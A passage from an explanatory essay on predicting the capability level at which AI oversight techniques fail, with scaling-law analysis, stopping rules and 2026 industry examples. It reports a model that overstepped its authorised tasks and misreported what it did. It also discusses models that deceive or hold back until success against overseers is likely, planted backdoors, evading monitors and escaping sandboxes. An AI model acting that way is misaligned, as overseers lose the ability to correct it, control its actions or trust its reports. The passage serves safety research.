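where $x$ is the scale, $d$ the position of the bend, $c_1$ the change in slope and $f$ how gradual the bend is. The other constants describe the curve before the bend and the value it approaches. The formula can describe a great many shapes after the fact. But while $x$ is far below $d$, the bracket is close to 1, and the measurements contain almost no information about where the bend will come. It also has six parameters, more than five models can determine. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tries to forecast without any fixed formula, and still describes the reliable prediction of performance on tasks as a challenge.

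Bends and reversals are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had compared models' task scores with how well the models predict text. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it declined, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

The same task could change category between studies. On one set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used different models and a different number of answer options. A set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend in one study because the models were too similar to reveal one. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers suggest that better methods may reduce some of these irregularities. For now, a developer can't assume that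 a curve that is smooth with one set-up will be smooth with another.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of score can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. If a model's accuracy per step rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, and errors are independent, its success rate on the whole task goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

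By 2026, the evidence did not fully support either side. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, summarise the research since then as showing that carefully chosen scores remove some of the irregularity but not all of it. Developers can still use Schaeffer's point. If a model would need ten correct steps in a row to get round a monitor, the developer should measure and extrapolate the accuracy of single steps, then calculate the chance of completing all ten, because a record of complete successes alone would give hardly any warning.

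### How much care the small models need

Some scaling curves look irregular only because the experimenters set up the weaker models badly. *Small-Scale Experiments* studies the most established kind of scaling law, which relates a language model's size and training data to how well it predicts text. The researchers fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. For each size, they trained models with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the best one.

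No usable law appeared with 4 or 16 combinations per model size. The law was visible but imprecise with 64, and became accurate only with 256. Small models are harder to set up well. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. If the same holds for prompts and other choices in oversight experiments, a weak overseer will look worse than it is, and the curve will have the wrong slope. The developer should therefore spend more effort on setting up the weaker models, where each attempt also takes less compute.

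Even the well-tuned law was reliable only up to about ten times the size of the models it was fitted to. Beyond that, laws fitted to separate samples of runs gave widely different predictions, because each had a different estimate of the level at which improvement stops. The researchers also compared two model designs, one of which was behind at every tested size. It would eventually overtake the other if they assumed a separate level for each design, but not if they assumed a shared one.

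The researchers recommend using a few widely spaced model sizes rather than many similar ones. In the medical example, the line and the S-curve almost coincide between 130 and 150, so ten more models in that range would do little to distinguish them, while a single model at 160 would be expected to score 83% under one curve and 81% under the other.

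## Setting a safety margin for failures the curve cannot show

Extrapolation works only if a technique gets worse before it breaks. A model that can recognise tests, or that has some reason to look aligned, may score well until the technique has already failed. The curve through the weaker models would then be flat, and we couldn't use it to predict the capability level at which the technique fails.

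A model that misbehaved only when it expected to get away with it could change its behaviour suddenly even if its abilities grew steadily. Suppose that getting round its overseers is worth $G$ to the model, that being caught costs it $L$, and that an attempt succeeds with probability $p$. On average, an attempt pays only if $pG > (1-p)L$, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If the penalty for being caught is nine times the value of success, an attempt is worthwhile only when the probability of success, $p$, is above 0.9. If four successive models would succeed 30%, 55%, 75% and 92% of the time, the first three would never try and the fourth would try at every opportunity.

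In December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture made a broader version of this objection in a discussion with Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF. He argued that people are bad at predicting when abrupt changes will happen, such as a system starting to represent knowledge in a new way. He expected such changes when models leave the laboratory and interact with the world. For example, a model that keeps notes on the internet no longer stores all its knowledge in its parameters, so tools that read its internal activity could miss part of its reasoning.

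Alfour also described overseers who can judge plans up to one day ahead. They train a model until it stops proposing bad one-day plans. The model then learns to plan years ahead, and the overseers approve a harmful plan because the harm comes later than they can foresee. Alfour didn't expect failed attempts to provide a warning either, because he thought a model would not misbehave in the real world until it had enough power to succeed.

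### How far the replies go

Christiano answered that models change how they represent information all the time, so researchers can study such changes long before they become dangerous. If a technique relies on a model being unable to tell a test from real use, developers can test for that ability. This is a good reply when the abrupt change is in an ability developers know to look for, and it is the reason to track abilities such as the no-CoT time horizon. It doesn't help with an ability nobody has thought of.

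Christiano asked why the overseer wouldn't keep up with the long-range planner. In the system he had in mind, the planner and an AI overseer are parts of the same model and learn from the same data, so whatever extends one's abilities should extend the other's. This argument doesn't apply to lay raters, who learn nothing when the model improves, and it applies only weakly to an older model that a developer keeps as a trusted overseer.

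He was less confident about deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals until they can no longer correct it. He put the chance of being able to study the problem in the laboratory, if it arises at all, at more than 50%. He also accepted that the change could be sudden. In one of his scenarios, a model behaves well until it is capable enough to incapacitate its overseer, with no failed attempts beforehand. He warned that RLHF with human raters might suppress the problem only up to human level, so that it first appears in models above that level.

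Christiano also doubted that developers need to know exactly when such a change will come, since he thought the timing mattered more for estimating the risk than for reducing it. His replies therefore give much stronger support to the view that developers can find and fix these failures early than to a forecast that a technique will last until a particular capability level.

The two largely agreed that a model that is well aligned by itself may become part of a larger system of tools and other models that is not well aligned. Christiano broadly accepted that RLHF and interpretability don't help with this form of the objection. A developer can at least run the tests on the whole system, with the tools and memory it will have when deployed.

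Google DeepMind's working assumption in 2025 was that capability grows roughly continuously. If so, the next model's general ability will probably not jump far past the measured range. But in the example of the four models, behaviour changed all at once even though the chance of success, $p$, grew smoothly. In that case, continuity helps only if the developer measures $p$ as well as behaviour, by instructing models to try to get round the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which teams of the company's strongest models continually try to escape its sandboxes, the closed environments where it trains and tests models. These tests could still understate $p$ if a model holds back.

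Some evidence also addresses the simpler worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better when tested. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was still useful for comparing them. These results are reassuring about models that merely react to tests, but they are weak evidence about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, because it would behave well in production too.

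To study a failure the curve cannot show, researchers can build the flaw into a model themselves and test whether a technique removes it. Hubinger and colleagues did this in 2024 with backdoored models, which misbehaved only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites their finding that RLHF, training on examples of good behaviour and training on adversarial prompts could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination.

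A developer could plant the same flaw in models of rising capability and plot how often auditors find it or training removes it. This would produce a curve for a failure that ordinary test scores hide, contrary to the claim that no such curve is possible. But the curve would measure only how well the technique works on a flaw that is already there. It wouldn't show at what capability level, if any, a model would develop the flaw by itself, and a flaw that a capable model developed might be harder to find than a planted one.

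### Techniques that fail together

If no single technique is certain to last, using several can help, but much less if they fail in the same circumstances.

Even a modest amount of shared failure removes most of the benefit. Let $s$ be the chance of a condition that defeats every technique, and $r$ the chance that any one technique fails without it. The chance that all $n$ fail is

$$P_n = s+(1-s)r^n,$$

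which can never be less than $s$. Suppose three techniques each fail 10% of the time, and half of that comes from the shared condition, so that $s=0.05$. All three then fail together 5% of the time, which is 50 times as often as if they were independent. Adding a fourth technique of the same kind would make almost no difference.

Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The table gives their verdicts on five of the techniques. Representation engineering means finding and altering the internal patterns that go with concepts such as honesty.

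| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme or sudden gains in capability | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | – |
| Deceptive alignment early in training | at risk | at risk | at risk | – | at risk |
| Models colluding with each other | – | at risk | at risk | at risk | – |
| Narrow bad data causing broad misbehaviour | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | – |
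| Judging a task is hardly easier than doing it | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | – |
| Alignment training generalises dangerously | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk |

The seventh condition is that developers may be unwilling to pay for a technique. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are cheap enough to avoid this problem, but they share almost every other weakness, so using all three protects a developer little more than using one.

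Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only dangerous generalisation threatens both. That may be too hopeful. They argue from formal results that debate can expose deceptive alignment, but only if debate succeeds. They also consider it plausible that the judge will no longer be able to follow the arguments, in which case debate won't expose anything. They reached their verdicts by argument rather than experiment, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. Their table and text partly disagree about the other two techniques, iterated amplification and Scientist AI.

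The capability margins of separate techniques can't be added together. Suppose a model is 5 ECI points below the estimated breaking point of RLHF and 9 below that of debate. Using both gives the developer a margin of at most 9 points, not 14, and only if debate is sufficient by itself. If the same condition defeats both techniques, such as the model learning to produce errors that no human judge can see, both may fail at a capability level below either estimate.

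### Setting the limit

Suppose the developer in the medical example has measured more models and now estimates that RLHF with lay raters will break at an ECI of 172, with a 90% interval from 168 to 178. The current model is at 167, and the developer expects the next one to score 170. That score is below the central estimate but inside the interval, so the developer should not rely on the technique alone for the next model.

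The interval also gives a rough probability that the technique has broken by a given score. If the lower half of the estimate follows a normal curve, that probability is about 2% at 167 and 20% at 170. The next model's score is also uncertain, and a standard error of 1.5 points raises the 20% to about 24%. To keep the probability at 5%, the developer would have to plan for a model at about 167.3, which is only slightly more capable than the current one.

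None of this covers failures that the raters' scores can't reveal. Suppose the developer judges that each new model has a 5% chance of such a failure, whatever its ECI. The total risk at 170 is then about 28%. Stopping at 160 would remove nearly all of the risk from the curve, but the other 5% would remain. A wider margin in ECI points therefore doesn't protect against hidden failures. The developer needs a safeguard that would still work if the model were misaligned, such as a sandbox with no internet access or a rule that a doctor approves every prescription. The 5% is a guess, but writing it down keeps the developer from treating the risk as zero.

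### Rechecks and a stopping rule

The developer doesn't have to wait for the finished model to find out whether the forecast was right. Training produces checkpoints, saved versions of the model along the way, and the developer can measure both capability and the technique on them. A stopping rule for the medical example might be:

Training pauses when a checkpoint reaches an ECI of 168, or when lay raters choose the right answer in fewer than 77% of 5,000 new pairs. It resumes only if the raters score at least 77% and a safeguard that doesn't depend on them has passed its own test.

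The threshold for breaking is 75%, but with 5,000 pairs, chance could raise a true score of 75% to just over 76%. At five minutes per pair, each recheck takes about 417 hours of rating, so the developer can do only a few and has to choose where to do them.

How far apart tests can safely be depends on how fast a model's abilities can change. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, called for testing at least once per doubling of effective training compute, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about it. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favours such close spacing because one ability, learning from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Tests at every doubling would fall at least twice within that increase. Tests at every fourfold increase might fall within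 it only once, perhaps near the start, when little of the ability had emerged.

Each recheck is also another chance to be wrong. If a sound technique has a 5% chance of failing each check, ten checks will stop a sound run about 40% of the time. Allowing one retest on new pairs after a failure cuts the chance of stopping a sound run to about 2.5%, but a broken technique that would pass a single check 10% of the time would then pass 19% of the time. The developer should fix the number of retests before training starts, because it will always be possible to justify another one later.

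The checks become weaker evidence when the developer also uses them to choose a snapshot of the model. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, objects to a process, described in one system card, of running the same tests on many snapshots and using the results to steer training until most of the tests pass. This process ensures that the released model passes most of the tests, so passing is no longer good evidence of alignment. Even without steering, if a bad snapshot has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent bad snapshots will pass by luck. Steering is worse, because training may fix the behaviour only in situations like those in the tests. The developer should keep one set of tests out of training altogether and use it once, on the model intended for release.

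### What OpenAI did in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes frontier developers' existing policies, which set conditions for halting development when safeguards are insufficient and include tests during training, before deployment and afterwards. OpenAI's actions in the second half of 2026 are a recent example of such policies in practice.

In August, after its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI first used smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour and gather evidence of alignment. This is close to forecasting from weaker models, but it works only if the large run fails in ways that the small ones reveal. OpenAI also introduced a rule that if staff can't establish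 within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity that caused it.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each capability level, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

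Parts of OpenAI's proposed training guidelines resemble the stopping rule above. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines say developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block training. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the training run, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

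In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thinks the proposal would be a large improvement but doubts that it amounts to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which matters because a blocked attempt may be the only sign of a hidden failure.

OpenAI announced the same day that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

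Rai and thezvi both describe OpenAI finding this failure by testing a model it had already trained, and neither mentions a published forecast of it. Someone may still have predicted it, but no successful forecast is known.

A curve against capability might not have predicted that GPT-6.1 Astra would exceed its authorisation. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning runs, according to the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes. If one of those runs produces an equally capable model that stays within its authorisation, then the fault lay in Astra's particular training run, and its capability level was not a breaking point. Testing checkpoints is better suited to failures like this than extrapolating from a curve.

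thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the outside reviews OpenAI has since added, under agreements signed on 16 November with four organisations whose assessments are to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These are the right questions about hidden failure, but the answers are not independent. If the reasoning behind subversion is not detectable, finding no attempts in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence that there were none.

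At the end of the month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide capability thresholds based on perplexity and other evaluations. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the criteria for the first would concern how well they can monitor their models. To turn this into a stopping rule, developers would have to agree, before anyone trains the model, on the perplexity at which they must stop and the monitorability score they must reach before continuing.
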